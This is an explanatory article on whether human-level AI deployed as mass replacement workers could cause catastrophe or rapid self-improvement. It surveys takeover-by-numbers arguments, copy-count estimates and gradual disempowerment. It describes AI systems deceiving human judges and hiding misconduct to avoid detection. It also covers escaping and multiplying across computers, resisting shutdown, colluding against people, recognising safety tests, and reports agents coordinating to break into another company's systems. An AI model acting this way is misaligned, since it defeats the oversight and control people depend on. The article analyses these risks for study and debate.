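# Human-level AI as replacement workers: whether wide deployment leads to catastrophe or to rapid self-improvement

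## What the scenario says and how its terms are used

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the work a skilled person can do through a computer, at similar quality and cost. Much of the writing on advanced AI discusses this level only briefly before moving on to machines far more intelligent than any human. But companies could do a great deal with human-level AI, because they could run as many copies as their computers allow and use them in place of people. Some writers think such a workforce could itself cause a catastrophe, meaning death on a very large scale or humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. Others expect its most important work to be improving AI, leading to far stronger systems within months. Many economists doubt that even economic growth will speed up much.

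### One job, three kinds of system

An accounts clerk at a mid-sized manufacturer matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders, asks the warehouse whether a delivery arrived, chases a manager who has not approved a payment, and closes the books each month. Software that reads a scanned invoice and proposes a cost code is a tool, because it saves typing but the clerk still decides what to do with the result and handles any exceptions.

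An AI worker is one running copy of an AI system, doing all or most of a job. In an accounts office, it would have an e-mail address and a login to the ledger. It would learn in its first weeks that one supplier tends to bill twice for freight, and it would bring roughly the same matters to the finance director as a good clerk would. If the number of invoices doubled, the firm would start a second copy.

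Superhuman AI means AI that is clearly better than the best human experts at most intellectual work, not only in a few fields. An AI that processed ten thousand invoices overnight would not qualify for that alone, since ordinary software has done sums faster than people for decades. A superhuman system could do an invoice clerk's job, but it could also refinance the company more skilfully than any banker and do better research than the best chemists in its laboratory.

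Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He described an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and works alone for weeks to finish a project. The phrase refers to an AI worker that an employer can take on with little reorganisation.

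Most of these writers also speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they set different thresholds for it. Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, including the job of an AI researcher, and he complains that others have weakened the term to mean a very good chatbot. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a newsletter essay from the period of GPT-4 (the model that OpenAI released in 2023), concerns a slightly higher threshold, the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed people at almost all economically meaningful tasks.

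### The claims in order

The scenario is a chain of four claims:

1. AI reaches human level on work done through a computer.
2. Extra copies of it are cheap.
3. Employers deploy those copies widely.
4. AI becomes broadly superhuman only later, or never.

Aschenbrenner's case for human-level ability starts from what GPT-4 lacked. He thought it had the raw ability to do a decent part of many jobs, but was held back by three limits. It lacked context, like a clever recruit who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or met the team. It could not use a computer as an employee does, and it could not think for long. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-4 could use only hundreds of them coherently on one problem. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that is a few minutes of work, while a working week takes hundreds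 of thousands of tokens and a project of several months takes millions. Aschenbrenner expected developers to remove all three limits by the end of 2027, but granted that progress could stall and produce only expert chatbots, not expert colleagues.

The claim that copies would be cheap depends on a model costing much less to run than to train. Karnofsky compares it to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run. Whoever trains a human-level system therefore already owns enough hardware to run many copies of it. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI had enough computing power in 2025 to run about seven million AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5. GPT-5 was not a human-level worker in the sense above, so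 the figure measures available computing power and not a workforce. Copies also might not be cheap at first. A commenter on the forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* expected someone to spend enormous sums on training a human-level system long before it could run at a decent speed. Employers would gain little from copies that think fifty times more slowly than a person.

Aschenbrenner predicted that, contrary to the usual history of business software, the drop-in worker would take much less effort to deploy than weaker models. With those models, a firm has to do the tedious work of changing its workflows and building connections to its own systems. He thought the drop-in worker might well arrive while firms were still struggling to integrate its predecessors, in which case the economic value of AI would jump rather than climb steadily. He allowed that regulation and social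 choice could slow the change in medicine and law. The prediction depends on the system being "drop-in". If it needs a supervisor, special access to data and a person who answers for its mistakes, the employer faces much the same reorganisation as before.

These writers differ most on the last claim, that a human-level stage would last long enough to matter. Aschenbrenner did not expect it to last. He argued that once AI can do AI research (all the research and engineering that makes AI systems better), millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Second Thoughts estimates that the transition would take years, if not decades, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for a training run to finish, much of the work in building a model is routine, and each further gain in intelligence may be harder to achieve than the last.

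Events could also happen in a different order from the list. 80,000 Hours thinks AI research may be easier to automate than many other jobs because it is purely virtual, has clear measures of success, faces no regulatory barriers, and is the work AI companies understand best. In that case, the accounts clerk could still be at work when superhuman AI appears, and employers would never have hired human-level AI on a large scale.

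### Four possible outcomes

If the claims hold, the AI workforce might bring about a catastrophe even if no system is superhuman. Karnofsky argues that misaligned AI workers, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, could defeat humanity through numbers and resources alone if they coordinated. A catastrophe could also happen without a revolt, through what writers call gradual disempowerment, in which humanity slowly loses influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people these institutions depend on.

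A different outcome is rapid self-improvement, called an intelligence explosion. The AI workers do AI research, the better systems that result do it even faster, and years of progress take place in months or less. This can lead to catastrophe if people lose control of the superhuman systems it produces, but it need not end badly. AI workers could also take control first and improve themselves afterwards.

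Finally, perhaps neither will happen. 80,000 Hours uses electric light as an example of how important technologies usually develop. It changed a great deal, but households with enough lamps did not keep buying more in a self-sustaining loop. AI could become very good at mathematics and programming but leave so many other tasks undone that the economy carries on as before.

Not everyone who expects slow change expects this quiet outcome. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. The faster camp, whose members mostly come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expects steady progress and then an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The slower camp, mostly economists, expects acceleration over 5 to 20 years as revenue from AI pays for more chips and robots, which is still extraordinarily fast by historical standards. The faster camp worries most about a sudden loss of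 control or a concentration of power, and the slower camp about gradual disempowerment.

### How the idea developed

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than the idea of the AI worker. Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that a machine could help to write its own programs and modify them after observing the results. I. J. Good developed this idea into an argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine early. His argument starts from a machine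 that is already superhuman, so it leaves open what a human-level machine would do and how long it would take to get from human-level to superhuman.

By the 2010s the intelligence explosion had become so central to debates about AI risk that sceptics could dismiss the risk by arguing against an explosion. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) considered an explosion relatively likely, but she would have expected general AI to threaten humanity's survival even if she knew that one was impossible. She argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have a use for more computers and a reason to avoid being switched off, and that one with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of machines. She did not find slow progress reassuring either, because governments and universities might fail to keep up even with a change that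 took years.

AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, asked whether an intelligence explosion or an AI takeover would come first. If AI's advantage over people is greater in programming AI than in taking over the world, he argued, the explosion comes first; if the reverse is true, a takeover could happen without an explosion. He saw no strong reason to be confident about either order. He also thought an AI system might decline to build a more capable successor because it could not ensure that the successor shared its preferences. Without an explosion, he thought, AI would exceed human abilities by a smaller margin, takeover attempts would fail more often, and containing AI systems would be a more useful precaution.

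In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether the process needs anything like a worker. He proposed that AI would develop as a growing range of services that perform tasks, including the task of developing new services. AI research would speed up as developers automated its parts, and improvement would occur across many separate systems under human direction rather than in a single machine rewriting itself. An accounts department would buy invoice reading, matching and correspondence as separate services, and no one system would do the clerk's whole job. Drexler did not call such a world safe, but its dangers would differ from those of a workforce with aims of its own. The industry's ambitions have since moved the other way, and 80,000 Hours describes the leading companies as trying to build a complete "digital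 worker" for open-ended tasks such as running a company.

Udell's post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* considers the case in which greater scale improves AI only slowly, so that self-improvement stays out of reach for some time. Human-level systems in that period could be a fairly safe source of data for researchers who study how to make AI do what people intend, or they could already be deadly. Udell leans towards the second view if the systems could seize their own servers and run many fast copies of themselves, which might take much less computing power than training a smarter successor. Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes raises the same worry in an economic setting, where the AI population can grow without escaping because people create it for profit and spread it through the economy.

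### The objection from uneven abilities

All of this assumes that "human level" is a point that a system reaches, but several critics doubt that there is such a point. One reader told Udell that the system he assumed was not human-level, because an AI that runs far faster than a person, in many copies with perfect coordination, is already a superintelligence. Second Thoughts makes a milder version of this point. AI workers would not tire or fall ill, they might share memories directly, and a team that depended on one expert could copy the expert. The essay's guess is that these advantages might make AI several times more productive than people of equal intelligence and experience.

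An AI's skills also develop at different rates. Another of Udell's readers pointed out that evolution favoured humans who could plan long-term to gain power over others, but AI training may not favour this ability, so an early general AI might be brilliant in some fields and poor at pursuing its own goals. 80,000 Hours considers it quite likely that AI's abilities will remain uneven into the 2030s. Such systems would earn substantial revenue and contribute to scientific breakthroughs but lack the long-range planning and continual learning that a job requires.

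This objection is serious for the picture of replacement workers. If the definition demands nearly all computer work, AI meets it only when its weakest skill is good enough. By the time AI can deal with the clerk's odd supplier and absent manager, it may have been superhuman at mathematics or breaking into computers for years, so there would hardly be a stage of merely human ability. The objection matters less for the two main fears, since either could come true before AI can close the books. An intelligence explosion needs AI that is good at AI research, and a catastrophe might need only a few dangerous skills.

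The results of recent models fit the uneven picture. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of advanced science on which guessing yields 25%. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4 scored 31 to 36% and GPT-5 scored 85 to 86%, while people with a doctorate in the field and access to Google scored about 70%. Yet it estimated that these models made researchers at the leading AI companies, who use them heavily, perhaps 3 to 30% more productive. These figures run only to the end of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so they are better read as a lower bound for October 2026. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is 2028, so on its own schedule even AI research, the job it knows best, still needs people.

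## The argument that human-level AI could take over by numbers

Most arguments that AI could overpower humanity start from a machine far more intelligent than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one with "cognitive superpowers", which could design new weapons, manipulate people at will and break into computers worldwide. Sceptics often reject such arguments because they doubt that intelligence alone gives so much power. In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues from numbers and resources instead, without relying on those powers. He compares AI workers to a large and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such a planet even if nobody on it is cleverer than people on Earth.

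### From one system to a rival population

The argument starts with a developer that has trained one human-level system and can run hundreds of millions of copies of it on the same computers. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, so the copies can earn money to rent more hardware. Some of them research how to fit more copies onto the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks the population could reach billions this way, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. If the copies then coordinated against people, the outcome would depend on each side's total numbers and resources.

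Karnofsky later put the point more strongly in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that no AI is ever smarter than a human. He also reminded listeners that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic, so he has a personal stake in the industry.

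Karnofsky estimates that the first few hundred million copies would equal only 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They would have to multiply before they outnumbered people, who in the meantime would own the data centres, rent out the machines and collect the profits. The argument therefore depends on people continuing to want more AI workers for a long time. It is also unclear whether outnumbering people would be enough to take over, since people would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and armies.

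### How many copies could run

*Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how many human-level systems could run at once by dividing the computing power available for running them by the computing power each one uses. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. He bases both figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors".

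Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power used to train the system could also run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 300 million copies running day and night would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

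The result is this large because the assumed training run uses so much compute. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why the hardware for a larger training run can afterwards run more copies, even though each copy needs more compute. The compute needed to run a model grows with its size, but the compute needed to train it grows with its size multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers have usually increased both size and data together, so training compute has grown faster than the compute needed to run each copy.

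Nobody has hardware on the scale that Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) puts OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 10^25 operations a day, and at that rate 10^30 operations would take about 270 years. If a much smaller training run produces human-level AI, its developer will be able to run far fewer copies at first. The developer could then look for more hardware elsewhere, since a small training run would have used only a small part of the world's supply.

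Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by running GPT-5 on the hardware it already had. It made one estimate from the number of chips and another from the number of ChatGPT messages, and arrived at a median of 19 trillion. It then estimated how many tokens make up a person's working day, using two methods that gave different results. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours and implies 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, according to measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. That implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the methods gave the median of seven million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

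The estimated number of workers depends heavily on the method. Dividing OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day by the computing power of a human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be 10^15 operations a second, gives only about 100,000 workers on the same hardware. Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14 operations a second would give about 1.2 million.

A more recent estimate, from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, covers only researchers. It starts from about 10^13 tokens a day at OpenAI. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. The paper allows for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

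Chan and colleagues' estimate does not independently confirm the estimate of seven million, because they follow Epoch AI's method and use a similar number of tokens. Their result is higher mainly because they assume a day's work takes fewer tokens. Both estimates describe one company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025, including for research and training. If every AI chip in the world ran copies at the rate used in the seven million estimate, there would be very roughly 100 to 160 million AI workers, compared with about 5 billion people of working age.

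A hundred million tireless workers would still be far outnumbered by humans. Reaching 5 billion would take about five more doublings of either the hardware or its efficiency. That could happen within years, since OpenAI's spending on computing power roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though Epoch AI notes that the growth may slow. The estimates support the worry about AI research much more strongly. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI developers at about 10,000, and even its lowest estimate of the number of AI workers is 40 times that.

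### What the counts leave out

Chan and colleagues say their figure holds only if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each problem instead of training a larger model. If human-level work needs 100 times as much computing per task, the same hardware can do only 1% as many tasks.

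The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they were meant to replace. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a programmer. A hundredfold increase would raise the AI's cost to between $100 and $1,000. Few employers would pay that, so researchers and governments would have some time to study the systems before millions of copies existed.

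They might not have long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in less than two years. But the figure comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and the cost of doing a whole job may fall more slowly.

A day's worth of tokens also doesn't amount to a day's worth of results. The estimate of 20 million researchers treats 5 × 10^5 tokens as a day's work, but that is how much models wrote during long attempts at a task, whether or not they did as well as an expert. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized* predicts that when AI first contributes more to AI research than people do, an average token will achieve considerably less than a second of a researcher's thought. The AI would make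 up for this by thinking at great length, splitting problems into small parts, and choosing among many solutions. Some work can't be done this way. As Chan and colleagues remark, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, and the same could be true of strategists.

A system that reaches human level through many small steps leaves a long written record of steps that a person could have thought of and can check. Hiding a plan would be harder for a workforce of such systems than for one whose members made large leaps unobserved. This safety advantage could disappear if developers trained the models to exchange information in a form that people cannot read.

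### Why the copies would turn against people

This argument doesn't explain why AI systems would attack anyone, as Karnofsky acknowledges. In his 2022 essay, he supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether those systems would succeed. Predicting a takeover also requires showing that the systems would have harmful aims and act on them.

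He tries to show this in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He uses "aim" to mean only that a system makes choices and plans that lead towards a certain state of the world, the way a chess program plays towards checkmate. This doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

The trouble begins in training, when developers reward answers and actions that look good to a human judge, who is sometimes wrong. If the judge rejects a true answer and accepts a false one, the training rewards the false one. A model that learns to tell judges what they will believe therefore scores as well as an honest model when the judge is right, and better when the judge is wrong. Adding more judges does not solve the problem, because the model can learn what convinces the whole panel.

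Karnofsky also expects training to produce aims that nobody chose. Evolution favoured humans who had more descendants, but people ended up wanting pleasure, status and much else, and they invented birth control. Similarly, developers who reward a model for useful inventions might get one that aims for something that only coincided with the reward during training, such as resources or signs of approval. A system with an ambitious aim will usually achieve more of it if it has more power and nobody can switch it off.

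These steps rest on large assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that developers keep training by trial and error, that they push AI towards ever more open-ended goals, and that they take no specific measures against the dangers he describes. He makes the last assumption to simplify the analysis, and it clearly does not describe every developer. He also finds the step from unintended aims to a bid for power less convincing than the rest of his case.

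Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates the same two questions in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with a population of 50 million. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the key question is whether it would. His geniuses are superhuman, since they surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so his judgement lends only limited support to a claim about human-level AI.

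Amodei rejects two extreme positions on that question. The first is that AI could never turn on its makers because they train it to obey, but developers have already seen models deceive, cheat and resort to blackmail in tests. The second is that training inevitably makes AI seek power. Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. It assumes a system that pursues a single goal, whereas researchers at his company find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from their training texts. He still thinks the risk is real, because models behave in many strange ways that nobody intended. He expects some of this behaviour to be persistent and destructive, and to do more harm as models become more capable.

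*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* sets out the usual case for a takeover in four premises: AI capable of disempowering humanity is possible, someone will build it, some of what people build will be misaligned, and a wide range of misaligned aims would make disempowering humanity useful. The argument from numbers bears only on the first. If Karnofsky is right, that premise can be true without superhuman intelligence.

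### Wide deployment and cautious deployment

Karnofsky describes two situations in which the copies might succeed. In the one he expects by default, companies deploy AI workers throughout the economy because it is profitable. The copies help make decisions in large firms and perhaps operate vehicles, robots or military equipment. They behave well nearly all the time, because an isolated revolt would fail. A few incidents occur, but the world does not give up AI because of them. A takeover would require some copies to have computers that people could not switch off, and enough of the others to side with them.

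In the other situation, people are cautious and allow human-level AI on only a small fraction of the world's computers. Karnofsky thinks this is in many ways the more dangerous of the two, because a single escaped copy could rent or break into the remaining computers and multiply with little competition. Borrowing a phrase from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, he describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

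With wide deployment, people make the many copies themselves, and the AI's difficulty is getting copies with different employers and tasks to act together. With cautious deployment, one copy is enough to start with, but it has to escape and then multiply without anyone noticing. Better computer security and checks on who rents large amounts of computing power would help a good deal under cautious deployment. They would help less under wide deployment, because the copies already have legitimate access to much of what they need.

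### Could people switch them off?

AI runs on machines that people can unplug. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AI workers to find a way to protect itself. People might not recognise the threat in time, and they might hesitate to shut down systems their firms depend on. If the AI workers gained some territory or powerful human allies, attacking them could become as risky as attacking a small country.

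Divided ownership of the hardware makes a general shutdown even harder. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. No single company or government could turn everything off, and the many owners would have to agree that the danger was real. But with so many owners, no single failure would give the AI control of all the machines.

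A shutdown would probably work against an early attempt, when the copies still depend on computers whose owners can disconnect them. It would be much less reliable after years of wide deployment. Chan and colleagues urge policymakers to work out procedures with data centre operators in advance, including ways to pause particular AI research tasks. This preparation would strengthen the objection considerably.

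The AI workers' lack of bodies raises a similar issue. Karnofsky answers that they could hire or persuade people to act for them and could operate machines remotely. Amodei adds that people already do many things for others they have never met. AI could therefore have effects in the physical world, but at first most of these would depend on human cooperation.

Robots could eventually remove this dependence, but building enough of them would take time. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that each robot has to be made in a factory from physical components, whereas software can spread almost instantly. Until there were enough robots, an AI population would rely on people to maintain the electricity supply and produce its chips, so it could not kill everyone without destroying itself. At least in the early years, this makes a takeover in which people stay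 alive but lose control more plausible than sudden extinction.

Karnofsky has doubts about extinction for a different reason. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that even an AI population that had taken over might let humans live, since it would give up very little by leaving them one planet. That outcome would still count as a catastrophe.

### Rival systems and early warnings

Different companies and governments will run different AI systems, and some of these might defend people against the others. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky includes among his hopes "checks and balances", in which AI systems might supervise and criticise one another well enough to protect human interests, even if none of them was safe alone. He also told Wiblin and Harris that safe AI systems could outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people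 restrain criminals.

However, he would be very nervous about relying on it. In his Cold Takes essay on AI aims, he argues that systems from different companies may end up with similar aims because their developers train them in similar ways. Even systems with different aims might cooperate against humanity and then divide the world between them, if they found it easier to make and enforce agreements with each other than with people. Amodei similarly points out that companies share training techniques, so a technique that fails at one may fail at all of them, and that there may be only a handful of underlying models in the world. He adds that good AI cannot always protect people from bad AI in fields where attack is easier than defence.

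Ten companies with ten AI systems therefore do not provide ten independent safeguards. How much rivalry protects people depends on how differently the systems were trained, whether they share weaknesses, and whether anyone has assigned the safe ones to monitor the others. Developers have some control over this, since they could choose a monitor with a different origin from the workers it monitors.

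Karnofsky expects warning signs, which might alert people before the danger became overwhelming. But he compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. The later Cold Takes essay describes how the response to early warnings could make matters worse. Suppose employers catch AI workers embezzling money, and the developer trains the models not to do it. Some models may become honest, but others may learn only to avoid thefts that someone would detect. The developer also withdraws the models it catches, so the ones that hide their behaviour best remain in use. Incidents become rarer, and most people conclude that AI is getting safer.

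But an honest AI workforce would also have fewer and fewer incidents. If good behaviour is equally compatible with safety and with patient deception, it cannot by itself show which is present. Amodei's essay gives some evidence that this problem is real. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of the company's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it treated a situation as real, it behaved worse.

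The same experiment suggests a way around this problem, because it did not rely on the model's behaviour alone. Researchers can look for signs of deception inside a model, although they cannot yet do so reliably enough to rule it out. They can also read what the model writes as it works. If these methods improve faster than AI's ability to hide things, warning signs will be much more useful than Karnofsky's account suggests.

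### Would copies act together more readily than people?

Large groups of human workers seldom act as one, even when they share a grievance. They have different interests and families, may not trust each other, and someone usually reveals the plan. Copies of one AI model might not have these problems. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suggests that minds with identical values could be extraordinarily good at coordinating. Each copy could also predict fairly well what the others would do by considering what it would do itself.

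Identical training does not guarantee a common purpose, though. If two copies each aim for a high rating from their own user, neither gains anything when the other succeeds. Copies would work together only if their aims concerned the same outcome in the world or each had something to offer the other. A model can also behave quite differently from one situation to the next, so thousands of copies with different instructions, colleagues and records of past work might develop different aims.

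There is already some evidence of unplanned cooperation. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into another company's systems. All of them were working on the same kind of test, so the incident does not show that copies with unrelated jobs would work together. But it does show that copies may not stay separate just because their developer intended them to.

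In a very large population, even rare exceptions matter. If 300 million copies were running and 999 out of every 1,000 would join a conspiracy, the remaining 300,000 could report it. If instead 999 out of every 1,000 were loyal, there would still be 300,000 potential conspirators, many times the staff of all the leading AI companies. People would be much better off in the second case, but only if the loyal copies could see what the others were doing and had someone to tell.

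## Arguments for catastrophe without an AI revolt

The takeover argument requires AI workers that have harmful aims and act together against people. But humanity could also lose control of its future even if every AI worker does what its employer asks. Governments and firms might gradually stop serving people because they no longer need them. A small group might use obedient AI workers to seize power. Or the economy might depend so heavily on a few AI models that a single fault could stop much of it at once.

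### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot work without people. People exert some control deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But governments and firms also need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative even when nobody campaigns for it. The paper argues that this second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

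People's influence over the economy comes mostly from their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Firms produce things because customers can pay for them, and most customers can pay because another firm needs their work. If AI workers replace them, the money goes to whoever owns the AI. Firms then have less reason to produce what ordinary households want and more reason to build data centres. Strikes also lose their force, because the employer can run more copies of the AI.

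Employers might replace human workers with AI even if none of them wanted a catastrophe. A firm that has people review every decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Human workers come with payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI workers have few equivalent costs. People who expect AI to take over a profession also have less reason to train for it, so employers may later need AI because they can't find enough skilled people.

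States depend on their citizens for money and force. A government funded by taxes on wages loses revenue when its people are sick or badly educated, so it has a reason to pay for hospitals and schools. That reason weakens if most revenue comes from the profits of AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Even a dictatorship needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a dictatorship needs.

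The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competitors that spread from person to person. The spread of a very destructive ideology used to be limited because it lost its supporters when their community collapsed. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such an ideology circulating with few human believers. In a milder version, people get most of their news, advice and companionship from AI, and human authors adapt their work to AI readers, much as they now adapt it to recommendation algorithms.

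### How a loss in one area spreads

Suppose companies in one country replace most of their office staff with AI workers. Their profits rise, and they spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising against limits on AI. The government now collects less tax from wages and more from these companies, so it hesitates to restrict them. Voters who object get much of their news from AI systems that the same companies run. Each of these changes makes it easier to replace the next group of workers.

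Companies have used economic power like this before. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping government policy and public attitudes. States also compete, so a government that wants to slow down may fear that its rivals won't. Nobody in this process has to plan to weaken humanity as a whole.

The process could lead to either of two outcomes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, perhaps wealthier than ever, but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

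Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on whether people could reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only when they have no realistic way to take the decisions back, replace the systems or change the rules.

There is good reason to believe that workers, taxpayers and soldiers have influence because others need them, and that they would lose some of it if AI replaced them. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that they would lose all of it, in every country, permanently, which is much less clear. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures in that direction but have no historical case showing where those pressures lead.

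The argument requires little superhuman ability, since an AI worker only has to be good and cheap enough for an employer to prefer it. But AI that is human-level only at computer work would leave nurses, electricians and soldiers in their jobs, and they could still strike or refuse orders. People would lose nearly all their economic importance only if AI could do physical work as well. Some of the more extreme outcomes, such as laws and markets too complex for any person to understand, seem to require AI well above the human level.

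### Would ownership or redistribution protect people?

People could live on profits instead of wages. Suppose a household earns $50,000 from work and $2,000 from shares, in an economy where 40% of income goes to the owners of capital. AI workers then take over all the work, output grows tenfold, and all income goes to owners. If the household still owns the same fraction of the country's capital, its income from shares rises 25-fold to $50,000, almost as much as its total income before.

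Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people wealthy in this way. But the household's share of national income has fallen by about nine-tenths, and its influence over what the economy produces has fallen with it. A household without shares would have no income. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that very fast growth could concentrate wealth even further. The $50,000 would also buy less if AI companies had driven up the price of land and energy.

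Even so, most people's share of wealth could fall without humanity losing control. If people own all the capital, they still decide what the economy is for, however unequal the ownership. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners also handed over so many decisions that their ownership became a formality. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because AI systems would make investment decisions too quickly and too well for people to check them. But owners who can still sell their shares or dismiss the management have more control than this suggests.

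Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would have less reason to listen to them, and it could threaten to stop the payments they depended on.

That risk is real, but the comparison with oil states does not show that it is unavoidable. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. In many democracies, pensioners do little paid work and receive large payments from the state, yet politicians compete for their votes. Defenders of the argument could reply that these societies still depend on younger workers. A country where almost nobody worked would be a much harder test of democracy, so redistribution would probably be safest if a government set it up while people still had economic leverage.

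### Would voters, courts and protesters keep control?

Legislatures regulate large companies, courts fine them and shareholders replace their directors, even though no voter fully understands the work these companies do and some are richer than many countries. The same institutions might control AI workers by holding each employer responsible for what its AI workers do. Nobody would have to follow every decision the AI workers make, just as the owner of a supermarket chain doesn't watch every cashier.

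Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Courts and regulators control companies partly through the people inside them, who can give evidence, report a crime or refuse to commit one. If AI workers do a company's work, an investigator may need other AI systems to understand it. The company can also use its wealth to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision, so that people would notice a loss of influence early. They also say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

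The comparison with companies is more reassuring for human-level AI than for superhuman AI. A human auditor can follow the work of a human-level AI clerk, at least by checking samples, and a legislature could reserve certain jobs, such as judge or army officer, for humans. These rules would cost money, and rival countries without them might grow faster. But a country can grow more slowly than its neighbours for a long time and still govern itself.

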